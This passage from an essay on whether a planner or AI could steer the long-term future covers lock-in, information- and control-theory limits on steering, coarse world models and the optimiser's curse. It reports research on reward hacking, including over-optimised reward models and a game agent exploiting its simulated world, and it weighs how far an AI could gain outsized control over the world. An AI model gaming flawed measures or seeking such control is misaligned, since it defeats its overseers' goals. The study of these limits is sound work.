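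Lock-in could also begin before anyone has the means to make it permanent. Suppose a world government can secure its rule for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how the risk of failure changes from one stage to the next. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the government has a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take it past ten thousand years, but only about a 6% chance of reaching a billion. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance of lasting forever is about 81%. So escape velocity requires each stage to be safer than the last, even though it is twice as long.

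The economist Robin Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. A billion years would be more than enough for most purposes, and the more pressing difficulty is how anyone would gain such dominance.

MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by only about a third this century, which leaves most of the uncertainty in place. His roulette wheel analogy also shows how lock-in differs from steering, because the ball always settles in one slot but nobody at the table chooses which one. A war, a rushed treaty or a badly written goal could lock the world into a state that no one wanted, and accurate copying would then preserve that state.

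## What information theory and control theory prove about steering

The smallpox campaign depended on finding out where the disease was. The leaders of the Great Leap Forward demanded grain without knowing how much there was. Theorems in information theory (the mathematics of communication) and control theory (the mathematics of feedback) make this link between knowing and steering precise. They limit any controller, from a thermostat to a superhuman AI, because they depend on the information and actions available to it, not on how clever it is.

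### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of a system measures, in bits, how uncertain its state is. If the system is in state *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit, and twenty independent switches of this kind have 20 bits. A switch that is on nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "on" is usually right. Entropy is zero whether a switch is certainly on or certainly off, so it doesn't measure whether the switch is in the state somebody wanted.

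Reliable steering still requires low entropy. To turn on all twenty switches from random settings, an agent must lower the wall's entropy by at least about as many bits as Garrabrant's measure gives for its success rate.

*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a system *X* and a reading *C*, it is

$$I(X;C) = H(X) - H(X \mid C)$$

where *H*(*X* | *C*) is the average uncertainty about the system that remains after someone has seen the reading. Suppose a sensor reports whether a switch is on, but errs 10% of the time. If the switch was equally likely to be on or off, the reading lowers the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so it carries about 0.53 bits. It may seem odd that so few errors destroy almost half the information. But in a hundred such readings, about ten are wrong and nobody knows which. Picking them out would take about 47 more bits, so the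 hundred readings are worth only 53.

A wrong report can still be informative. If every official in the Great Leap Forward had inflated his harvest by the same known factor, the government could have divided by that factor to recover the true figures. Exaggeration destroys information when it varies in ways the reader can't work out.

### A response for every disturbance

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), set out his law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under this law, a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are distinct disturbances to cancel.

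Suppose a clock may be fast by any whole number of hours from 0 to 11. A repairer who can turn the hands back by any of those amounts can always correct it. If the repairer's tool can only turn them back by 0, 4 or 8 hours, at least four errors will remain possible however well the repairer uses it. In general, with *D* disturbances and *R* responses, the number of possible outcomes is at least *D*/*R*. A larger target requires fewer responses, so a repairer who would accept any of four errors needs three instead of twelve.

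Having the right response available is no use unless the repairer also knows how fast the clock is. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected his law with Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove. For the hundred sensor readings, the correction channel would be a second line on which somebody who can see the switches reports which readings are wrong. Shannon's theorem implies that this line must carry at least about 47 bits, whatever code is used.

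Ashby's law assumes that different disturbances, met with the same response, lead to different outcomes. Many systems don't behave like that. Thick walls, for example, keep a house at a steady temperature without responding to anything, which engineers call buffering. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects to Ashby's slogan on these grounds, citing a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a fairly complex environment. The law therefore sets a minimum on the variety of a controller's responses only for the disturbances that the system doesn't absorb by itself. People who use the law to argue that society is too varied for anyone to control need to show that society would absorb little of that variety by itself.

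### What an observation is worth

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) puts a price on observation. Let Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> be the entropy that a controller removes with feedback, and Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> the most that any fixed action could remove without looking. Then

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

where *I*(*X*;*C*) is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's state, which selects the action. Each bit that the controller observes is worth at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

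*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* proves this limit by treating a feedback controller as a collection of blind controllers, one for each possible reading. The uncertainty about the system starts at *H*(*X*), and the reading lowers it by *I*(*X*;*C*) on average. After the reading, the controller can do no better than the best fixed action applied to the remaining uncertainty. Averaging over all possible readings cannot reduce the entropy further, so the total reduction is at most *I*(*X*;*C*) plus the most that a blind controller can achieve.

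Suppose a controller's goal is to have a switch on, and it can either flip the switch or leave it alone. Flipping only swaps the two states, so without a sensor the controller cannot reduce the switch's entropy, and the first term is zero. With the sensor that errs 10% of the time, the controller can flip the switch whenever the reading is "off", which leaves the switch on 90% of the time. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a reduction of 0.53 bits. This equals the information the sensor provides, so no other rule for using the sensor could reduce the entropy further.

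A second independent reading of the same switch adds only about 0.21 bits, because much of what it reveals is already in the first. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) proves more generally that when a controller measures repeatedly, only the new information can lower the entropy further. With two readings, the controller is still right only 90% of the time, because it has to guess when they disagree. With three, it can take a majority vote, which is right 97% of the time. If the same fault causes every error, extra readings add nothing.

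A controller can also waste information. Suppose the switch was already on 95% of the time. A controller that trusts the same sensor lowers this to 90%, even though each reading carries about 0.12 bits of information. It should ignore the sensor, because the switch is more likely to be on even after an "off" reading. In another example, from Touchette and Lloyd, a controller measures how far a system is from its target and subtracts that distance. If the measurement noise is as large as the original spread, this replaces the original random error with another that is typically as large. Subtracting half the measured distance uses the full half-bit of information in the measurement and reduces the spread by about 30%.

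The first term of the bound matters as much as the second, because some actions force many starting states into one without any observation. A lever that turns on all twenty switches removes 20 bits of uncertainty from a randomly set wall, even if the person pulling it cannot see the switches. Heating surgical instruments kills the bacteria on them without anyone having to identify the bacteria. The bound therefore requires one bit of knowledge for every bit of steering only where the available actions just rearrange possibilities. A planner with actions that force many states into one needs far less information, and much of engineering consists of finding or building such actions.

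The entropy that such actions remove from one place has to go somewhere else. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a switch whose state nobody knows, where forcing it into one position releases one bit of entropy as waste heat, perhaps as a single photon. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, which would hardly constrain a machine running on mains electricity.

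### Errors that grow

The Touchette–Lloyd bound covers a single action, but many targets require control over a long time. A system that tends to return to its target, like a ball in a valley, may need only an occasional push. But if errors grow by themselves, as when balancing a broom on a palm, the controller needs a steady supply of information.

Control theorists know the minimum for linear systems, in which the next error is a fixed multiple of the present one, plus any disturbance and the effect of the controller's action. With several variables, a linear system has several directions of motion, each with its own growth factor λ. The *data-rate theorem* states that a controller can stabilise the system only if the information it receives per step satisfies

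$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| \ge 1} \log_2|\lambda_i|$$

The controller needs no bits for directions in which errors shrink. If errors double in one direction, quadruple in another and halve in a third, it needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. Sekhar Tatikonda's MIT thesis, *Control under communication constraints* (2000), and his later work with his supervisor Sanjoy Mitter are among the main sources. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) deals with systems that are also subject to random disturbances.

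*Control Capacity* (2017) illustrates why by writing the error as a binary number. Doubling the error moves every digit one place to the left, so at each step a digit that was too small to matter becomes one that does. To stop the error growing, the controller has to cancel one digit per step, which it can do only if it knows that digit.

Suppose a system's error doubles each step, and a disturbance then moves the system up to half a centimetre either way. The controller starts with the position known to within a range 1 cm wide. Before each message, that range doubles in width and then widens by another 1 cm. The message identifies which part of the range the system is in, and the controller moves the middle of that part back to the target.

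| What the controller receives | Width of the range after 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 m | 21 km |
| One bit every second step | 79 cm | 26 m |
| One bit every step | 6 cm | 11 cm |
| One of three messages every step | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| Two bits every step | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm |

One bit per step is exactly the threshold, and it cancels the doubling but not the disturbances, so the range keeps growing by half a centimetre per step. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that with one message per step, controlling an error that grows by a factor of *a* each step requires ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 possible messages, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down. Doubling therefore requires three possible messages, while growth by a factor of 1.9 requires only two. Their result also covers disturbances that have no maximum size,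 which would eventually push the system outside any fixed range. After a large shock, the controller widens its range, which makes its messages coarser, and then narrows it again. The method still works if a small fraction of the messages is lost.

Bits beyond the threshold make control more precise. With *R* bits per step, the range in the example settles at a width of 1/(2<sup>*R*</sup> − 2) centimetres, so ten bits keep the system within a range about a hundredth of a millimetre wide. Recent papers study this relationship between information and precision as a rate–cost trade-off. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in continuous-time control with a biomolecular application* (2025) covers systems that change continuously instead of in steps, and *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) covers nonlinear ones. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (2026)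 studies the related question of how well any controller can perform with a given set of sensors.

Almost no real system is exactly linear. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that the formula for linear systems still holds for nonlinear ones near a balance point, using the growth factors at that point. In linear systems the same formula also covers holding the system inside a larger region and bringing it back from anywhere, but in nonlinear systems these are separate problems with different answers. Touchette and Lloyd's bound is not limited to linear systems or to behaviour near a balance point. They applied it to a simple chaotic equation, in which small errors grow on average at every step, and found that feedback could hold the system near an unstable point only if each measurement supplied at least as many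 bits as the growth added. In their simulation the controller held it there for a hundred steps, and the irregular motion returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

The threshold depends on the logarithm of the growth, so a controller can correct even a fast-growing error with few bits if they arrive on time. For an error that grows a thousandfold per step, it needs only about ten bits per step, but it must keep receiving them. To control the doubling error for a hundred steps from a single initial measurement, it would need to know the starting position to about thirty more decimal places, and the first disturbance would make most of those digits useless. An AI that can observe and correct as it goes can therefore steer an unstable system for much longer than one that must commit to a plan at the start.

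Only information about the state an AI is trying to control helps it steer. An AI is unlikely to lack data, since an ordinary video camera delivers millions of bits per second, but the data may be irrelevant to that state. For example, a satellite can photograph every field in a country without recording anything about what its finance minister intends to do.

### Opening a lock

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, conjectured in *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?* that observing *n* more bits lets an agent perform at most *n* more bits of optimisation. To make this precise, he gave the agent a random goal, written as a long string of bits. The agent chooses an action using its goal and its observation, and the world produces an outcome. The number of bits of optimisation is the mutual information between goal and outcome, which measures how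 much an onlooker could learn about the goal by seeing the outcome.

The conjecture holds in his first example. The agent chooses a single bit, and the outcome is 0 if it matches a hidden random bit and 1 if it doesn't. If the agent can't see the hidden bit, it has no influence, because each outcome is equally likely whichever bit it chooses. If it can see the hidden bit, it can produce whichever outcome it wants, so one bit of observation allows one bit of optimisation.

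Wentworth then refuted his own conjecture, building on attempts by a commenter, Yair Halberstadt. His counterexample is a channel that accepts a million-bit message only if it comes with the right 50-bit password, and otherwise gives an outcome of 0. An agent without the password has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of guessing it, so it controls about a billionth of a bit on average. An agent that has observed the password controls a million bits, so 50 bits of observation can add twenty thousand times as many bits of optimisation.

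The message can be any length, so even a one-bit password can give an arbitrarily large gain. An agent that guesses the password gets its message through half the time, so learning it adds about half the message's length, or half a million bits for a million-bit message. The pseudonymous blogger dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, drew the same conclusion from a rule that copies the rest of an action into the outcome whenever its first bits match a key. In these examples, each bit observed roughly doubles the amount of optimisation. Wentworth noted that doubling can't be the general limit, because his first example goes from zero to one, and he left the best possible bound as an open question.

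The lock is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's bound, even though they allow at most one extra bit to be removed per bit observed, because of how they define the bound's first term. For example, a store might hold a million random bits that stay as they are unless someone with the password overwrites them. Overwriting replaces every possible content with the same one, just as the lever does with the switches. In their longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd define the first term as the most a fixed action could remove from *any* starting distribution, including one in which the password is the one the action uses. A fixed action removes the full million bits from that distribution. The 50 bits observed raise the ceiling to 1,000,050 bits, and the agent stays below it. If the first term covered only the actual starting distribution, in which the password is random, the lock would break the bound.

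In Wentworth's own version, the two measures differ even more. A wrong guess nearly always produces 0, so the outcome is almost certain and has almost no entropy, even though the agent is powerless. Wentworth's measure reflects how many different outcomes the agent could have chosen, so it is better for questions about what an AI could do with a goal that nobody knows in advance.

Bank passwords and safe combinations work this way, and a world full of them could give an AI far more than one bit of control per bit of information. But someone had to build each lock and the system behind it, and a password gives access only to what that system can do. Someone who steals a bank password can move the money in the account, but can't use the password to end malaria. How much of the future an AI could control through such locks with a little information is an empirical question that no theorem addresses.

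### Influence lost on the way

Wentworth has also proved a limit on how much an agent can optimise at a distance, in space or time. Suppose the agent's actions affect one part of the world, which affects the next, and so on until the effect reaches the target. He measures optimisation by how far the agent shifts the probabilities at each stage from a baseline, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. This divergence can only stay the same or fall from one stage to the next.

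The proof takes a near stage and the stage after it, and works out how far the agent has shifted the pair of them together. The far stage responds to the near one by the same rules whether or not the agent acted, so the shift in the pair equals the shift in the near stage alone. One can also count the far stage first and then whatever shift remains in the near stage:

$$D_{\text{near}} = D_{\text{far}} + D_{\text{near}\mid\text{far}} \ge D_{\text{far}}$$

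The remainder cannot be negative, which gives the result.

Suppose an agent chooses "yes" where a coin toss would otherwise have decided the answer, then sends its answer along a line of people who each reverse it 10% of the time. The agent's influence on the answer is 1 bit at the start, 0.53 bits after one person, 0.32 after two, 0.08 after five and less than 0.01 after ten. The loss comes from these random reversals, so a line of people who always repeated the message correctly would preserve the full bit.

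The limit also explains the lock example. The password lets the agent control a million bits of the outcome, but the agent must still supply a million-bit message. A little observation can therefore make a great deal of optimisation possible, but the agent's actions must contain at least as many bits as the outcome, measured against the same baseline.

Readers of the proof raised the case of an agent that starts a superintelligence by sending a few lines of code. The agent would have an enormous effect on the world, yet the bound counts only the bits in those lines. The reply was that the sender could not choose among many different superintelligences without sending more bits. This is correct but not very reassuring, because a page of 2,000 random characters already contains more than 10,000 bits, enough to single out one possibility in 10³⁰⁰⁰, and an AI with an internet connection could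 almost always send as many bits as it needed.

The baseline is a problem here too, because the theorem's limit depends on it. If the baseline is pressing buttons at random, a player who can press or release 10,000 buttons per second for an hour has 36 million bits of output. If the baseline is an untouched keyboard, any key press is infinitely surprising, and the theorem sets no limit.

The proof also assumes that the agent acts only once. If the agent could stand beside each person in the line and correct mistakes, each correction would be a further action based on what it saw, and its influence would not fade. Distance therefore weakens an unsupervised plan much more than one the agent can keep adjusting.

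### Assumptions about the world, the goal and the opposition

All these results assume that somebody already knows how the system responds to each action. Ashby's repairer knows that turning the hands back four hours removes a four-hour error, and the designer of the controller for the doubling error knows that it doubles. If the position is between 9 and 10 cm and the growth factor is exactly 2, the next position will be between 18 and 20 cm. If the factor is known only to lie between 1.8 and 2.2, the next position could be anywhere between 16.2 and 22 cm. That range is nearly three times as wide, so the controller needs about one and a half extra bits to make up for it. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives bounds for such cases and shows that dividing the range in the best way, instead of into equal parts, reduces the information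 the controller needs. These bounds still require known limits on the growth factor, and nobody has such limits for the response of an economy to a new technology.

The theorems also account for the information a controller needs, but not for the time it takes to find a suitable rule for choosing actions. They prove only that such a rule exists or that none does. A hundred on-off readings have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many for a controller to look up the right response to each in a table. If greater intelligence helps with steering, it may help most by finding the rule and by inventing actions that need less information.

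The goal also has to come from outside the theory. A controller that reliably turns every switch off removes as much entropy as one that turns them all on. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to cost functions, which can penalise some errors more than others, but someone still has to specify the costs.

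Steering can still work against an opponent whose disturbances are limited in strength. The widths in the table for the doubling error hold for every disturbance of up to half a centimetre, including one chosen by an enemy who knows the controller's rule. *Rate-cost Trade-offs in H-infinity Control with Initial State Uncertainty* (2026) belongs to a branch of control theory that plans for the worst disturbance of a given strength instead of a typical one. The guarantee fails if the opponent can push harder than the designer allowed for or can tamper with the messages. A single false message that shifts the controller's estimate by 1 cm leads to an error of about 10 metres ten steps later, unless the controller detects the error from a true message in time.

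## The objection that models of possible futures are too coarse

The bounds on control assume that somebody already knows how the system responds to each action. These responses are easy to know for a wall of switches, but for an economy or a war an agent has only its world model, which must leave out almost everything. The agent therefore chooses among descriptions of futures, each covering countless detailed states that it can't tell apart, and some possibilities have no description at all. A target that looks tiny in the model may include a wide range of possible outcomes that nobody has examined.

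A stronger optimiser doesn't obviously avoid this problem. It compares more plans, which makes it more likely that the top plan ranks first because of a mistake in the model.

### Small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage's analysis has two states of the world, one where the sixth egg is good and one where it is rotten. It leaves out whether the stove works or a guest is allergic to eggs. Savage called a simplified problem like this a *small world*. Each of its states stands for a huge set of states of the *grand world*, which would include everything that could matter to the cook.

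Savage thought it absurd to plan one's whole life in the grand world, but he had no general rule for choosing a small one. He also saw that an agent's choices could be consistent within a small world whose probabilities did not match those of the grand world. So an agent can choose badly without making any error that a check of its reasoning would reveal.

Suppose each of the twenty switches on the wall has a 1% chance per hour of slipping off, and the agent's model records only whether at least fifteen are on. If exactly fifteen are on, the chance of falling below fifteen within the hour is about 14%. If all twenty are on, it is about one in 30 million. The model treats both cases as the same state, so no single figure for the risk would be correct for both.

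A model that records the number of switches on, from 0 to 20, avoids this, because any two walls with the same number on have the same chances of moving to any other number. Mathematicians call a grouping with this property *lumpable*. Here the grouping reduces 1,048,576 detailed states to 21 without losing anything the agent needs. Coarse-graining therefore does damage only when it groups states that behave differently.

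Large plans often have targets with this flaw. A health ministry that aimed for zero *reported* cases of smallpox could have hit its target while the disease spread through villages that didn't report it. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of producing the state the agent described, but a state fitting that description has only a 40% chance of being what the agent wanted. The plan's reliability is then 36%. The agent can't calculate the 40% because its model doesn't distinguish the good cases from the bad ones.

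### Possibilities missing from the model

An agent is *unaware* of a possibility if it has never thought of it. Philosophers distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, in which the agent has the possibility in mind but doesn't know how likely it is. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss unawareness at length in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). An agent can become more aware by splitting a possibility into finer ones, or by adding one that lay outside everything it had considered.

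An agent that knows its list of possibilities is incomplete can add a catch-all entry, "something else", but it has to give that entry a probability and a value without knowing what is in it. Under a proposed rule called reverse Bayesianism, discovering a new possibility leaves the probabilities of the old ones unchanged relative to each other. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule, because a discovery can affect the old possibilities unequally. For example, if a detective thinks two suspects equally likely to be guilty, then learns that the house has a back door to which only one of them had a key, the odds between the two should change.

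If the unlisted possibilities affected every plan equally, an agent could ignore them, because its ranking of the plans would stay the same. The detective's case shows why the agent can't assume they do.

In a series of essays from 2025, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni applied the problem to people who want to do the most good over the whole future. He argued that they are unaware of so many consequences, and understand others so vaguely, that they may have no grounds for ranking one action above another. The argument is strongest for such a broad goal, because almost any unforeseen consequence bears on it. It is weaker for a company that wants to launch a product next year, because most of what the company has failed to imagine will not affect the launch.

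### The optimiser's curse

An agent that compares a million plans and keeps the best achieves about 20 bits of optimisation, but only if it can tell which plan is best. If its estimates are flawed, the plan it rates highest tends to be one it has overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

Suppose the true values of a million plans and the errors in their estimates are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each estimate is the sum of a value and an error, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of a million draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 4.9, so the highest estimate averages about 1.41 × 4.9 = 6.9. Values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average half of that estimate comes from the plan's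 true value, which is about 3.4.

| Plans compared | Estimated value of the chosen plan | Its true value, on average | True value of the best plan available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 8.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

Searching still helps in this case. The chosen plan is worth about 3.4, compared with 0 for an average plan, and a wider search finds a better one. But about one plan in 3,400 is worth at least 3.4, so the search has achieved fewer than 12 bits instead of the 20 it should have. If the errors are three times as spread out as the true values, the best-looking of a million plans has an estimated value of 15.4 but a true value of only about 1.5.

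An agent that knows how large its errors tend to be can correct for the curse by halving every estimate in the table. Its estimate for the chosen plan will no longer be too high on average, but it will choose the same plan because halving preserves the ranking. The correction changes the choice only if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimated value of 3 with a typical error of 0.5, and a novel plan has an estimated value of 6 with a typical error of 2. The agent should keep 80% of the first estimate and 20% of the second, which puts the familiar plan ahead by 2.4 to 1.2.

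The bell curve makes huge errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that the agent overestimates one plan in 100 by more than 10, one in 10,000 by more than 100, and so on. Among a million plans, the largest error will typically be around 1,000. True values rarely go beyond 5, so they have almost no influence on which plan looks best. The plan the agent chooses will therefore have a true value of about zero on average, no better than a plan picked at random.

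Statisticians call distributions with so many extreme values *heavy-tailed*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, examines their effect on AI training. Developers often train a language model to score well on an imperfect measure of quality, with a penalty for moving too far, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, from its original behaviour. The paper proves that if the measure's errors are heavy-tailed, some ways of behaving score arbitrarily high but barely differ from the original and are no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty improves quality. Kwa and his colleagues tested several publicly available measures, and the errors looked light-tailed.

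That is reassuring about those measures, but less so about plans for the world at large. The independence assumption is doubtful there, because the plans with the most impressive predicted results will often be furthest from anything the model's builders could check.

Long plans give a model more chances to go wrong. If a hundred-step plan needs every one-step prediction to be right, and each is right 99% of the time, the plan works 37% of the time. Even if the plan can work despite some wrong predictions, the errors add up. If the model puts at most 1% of the probability on the wrong outcomes at each step, up to about 18% may be on the wrong outcomes after twenty steps. In a chaotic system, small errors also grow exponentially, so for some questions there may be no adequate coarse model.

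### Experiments on over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of hard optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A *reward model* is a program that learns from human judgements to predict how much people will like an answer. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model's answers against one of these. They could then use the large model to check how good the answers were by its standard.

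The imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised answers and the original ones. When the language model produced many answers and kept the one that the imitation scored highest, the true gain followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the imitation. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back to zero at twice that distance. When the researchers used reinforcement learning (training by reward), the gain followed *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), which returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger imitations, and ones trained on more data, let the optimisation go further before the answers got worse. So a better model of the goal postpones the problem without removing it.

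Later work has focused on when to stop adding candidates. Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that choosing the top-scoring answer can make results worse once there are enough candidates. They also gave a more pessimistic selection rule whose results do not deteriorate as candidates are added. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, found that results improve and then decline under several selection methods, and proposed a way to locate the peak. Both remedies require some estimate of how unreliable the score is.

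Those experiments used a flawed measure of success, whereas David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) describes a case in which the predictions were flawed. They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100. When the imitation had very little randomness, the agent averaged 2,086 inside it but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than the 210 average for random moves. It had found ways of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing.

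Ha and Schmidhuber then made the imitation more random, which made its flaws harder to exploit. This also made training harder and less faithful to the game, but at the best setting the agent's score in the real game rose to 1,092, while its score inside the imitation dropped to 918.

### When the better forecast gives the worse result

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) used simulated fisheries to show that choosing the model that predicts best can fail to solve the problem. In one simulation, striped bass and cormorants both feed on three competing species of herring. A manager can count the bass and cormorants but not the herring, and has to fix the amount of fishing at the start. Half of the manager's goal is to conserve the cormorants, and the rest is to catch bass and herring.

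The manager has two simplified models, both of which treat the three herring species as one. The first keeps the correct feeding relationships and accurately forecasts the numbers of bass and cormorants. The second omits the feeding link between bass and herring, and its forecasts are poor. Yet the best policy according to the accurate model achieves only 38% of the attainable value, while the best policy according to the poor one achieves nearly all of it. The accurate model also correctly predicts the decline that its policy causes, so the manager would have no reason to doubt it.

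A simpler simulation, with one species of fish and a new catch limit each year, shows how this can happen. If future catches count as much as present ones, the best policy is roughly to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest. A model that gets this size right will lead to the right policy even if its growth figures are wrong everywhere else. In Boettiger's simulation, the model that forecast poorly had growth peaking at the right stock size. The model that forecast well followed the true growth curve much more closely overall but had growth peaking at too small a stock, so its policy led to overfishing.

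Learning from experience made the results worse. The manager began 99% confident in the model with the better policy and compared each year's forecasts with what happened. After a single update, the manager was almost certain of the other model. This lowered the long-run value of the catch by 58% compared with using the better policy throughout. With 42 candidate models instead of two, the loss was 32%.

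Boettiger notes that these simulations can't show how common the trap is in practice. The single-species trap would disappear if the true model were among the candidates and the manager had enough data, but no real manager has the true model. The result both supports and weakens the objection. A crude model was good enough for nearly optimal control, so inaccuracy alone doesn't prevent steering, but the manager struggled to know which inaccuracies were harmless.

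### Keeping only the distinctions that matter

Defenders of the feasibility argument can reply that a planner doesn't need a complete description of the future. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, compares a model to a subway map, which is excellent for getting from Brooklyn to Queens but useless for finding the hills. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) states that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of an agent's environment.

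The idea has an exact version in AI research. Christopher Grimm, André Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models *value equivalent* if a planner would get the same answers from both. Take a set of policies and a set of functions *v* that assign a long-run value to each state. A model *m̃* is value equivalent to the true environment *m* if, for every policy π and function *v* in those sets, and from every state,

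$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde m,\pi}[r + \gamma v(s')] = \mathbb{E}_{m,\pi}[r + \gamma v(s')]$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state and γ is the discount rate. The two models may differ in every other respect. For an agent that cares only about how many switches are on, a model that mixes up the third and seventh switches can be value equivalent to a perfect one.

MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games at a very high level without being given the rules. Its world model is coarse. It leaves out what the board or screen will look like and predicts only rewards, how good a position is, and which moves are promising, since a search needs nothing else.

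A model like this is reliable only for the kinds of policies and value functions it was built around. Grimm and his colleagues proved that as the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models remain value equivalent to the environment, until in the limit only an exact model does. Jinke He and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023), they showed that MuZero's model was unreliable for evaluating policies unlike those it had met in training. A planner searching for an unprecedented plan has to evaluate such policies.

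The reply also assumes that a suitable summary exists and that the agent can find it. Chess has known rules and a finite number of positions, so in principle there is a perfect table of how good each position is. *The Structure of Opacity* notes that nobody has found a compact substitute for that table. A neural network with 270 million parameters, trained on the evaluations of a leading chess program, plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead, but is still weaker than that program. The essay adds that one usually can't tell in advance whether a shortcut exists, and the only way to find out may be to look for one and fail.

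### Avoiding doubtful details and learning on the way

A planner can also prefer plans, such as ring vaccination, that would work under many different models. Boettiger gives a rule for fisheries that needs no forecast. Managers raise the catch slightly if the stock has grown and otherwise lower it slightly. The rule isn't optimal, but it works reasonably well for a wide range of growth curves.

AI researchers have built planners that avoid relying on a model where it may be inaccurate. *MOPO* (2020), by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, trains an agent inside a learned model but reduces its reward wherever the model's predictions seem uncertain. This encourages the agent to stay where the predictions are reliable. The method works only if the estimated uncertainty is a good guide to the model's errors, and a model that omits a possibility altogether may make wrong predictions with low estimated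 uncertainty.

Caution can also prevent an agent from reaching a small target. If only a few unusual plans lead there, an agent that rules out everything unfamiliar may rule out all of them. It may then have to settle for a larger target, or run experiments to reduce its uncertainty about the unfamiliar plans.

Closed-loop control lets an agent replan after every step, so its model needn't stay accurate to the end. But the fisheries manager did this too, and fell deeper into the trap. Replanning corrects errors about the present state, but it doesn't correct a wrong model if the agent's own policy keeps producing observations that fit it. Boettiger suggests escaping the trap by trying something that no candidate model recommends, such as cutting the catch for a few years to see whether the stock recovers as predicted. This would take the fishery into a range where the wrong model's errors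 become visible.

Experiments of this kind are feasible for a fishery, where an unnecessary cut costs some income and the manager can reverse it. They are much harder for a plan with one chance to succeed. A government can't release a new technology, see how society changes over twenty years, and then start again with a better model. The reply is therefore convincing only for targets that an agent can approach in small, reversible steps.

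### Whether a good controller must contain a model

Some theorems seem to answer the objection by proving that any successful agent must already have a good model. The oldest is the good regulator theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anyone who wants to regulate a system well has to model it.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in some random state, a regulator sees the state and responds, and the state and response together determine an outcome. They call a regulator good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible and uses no unnecessary randomness. They prove that a good regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

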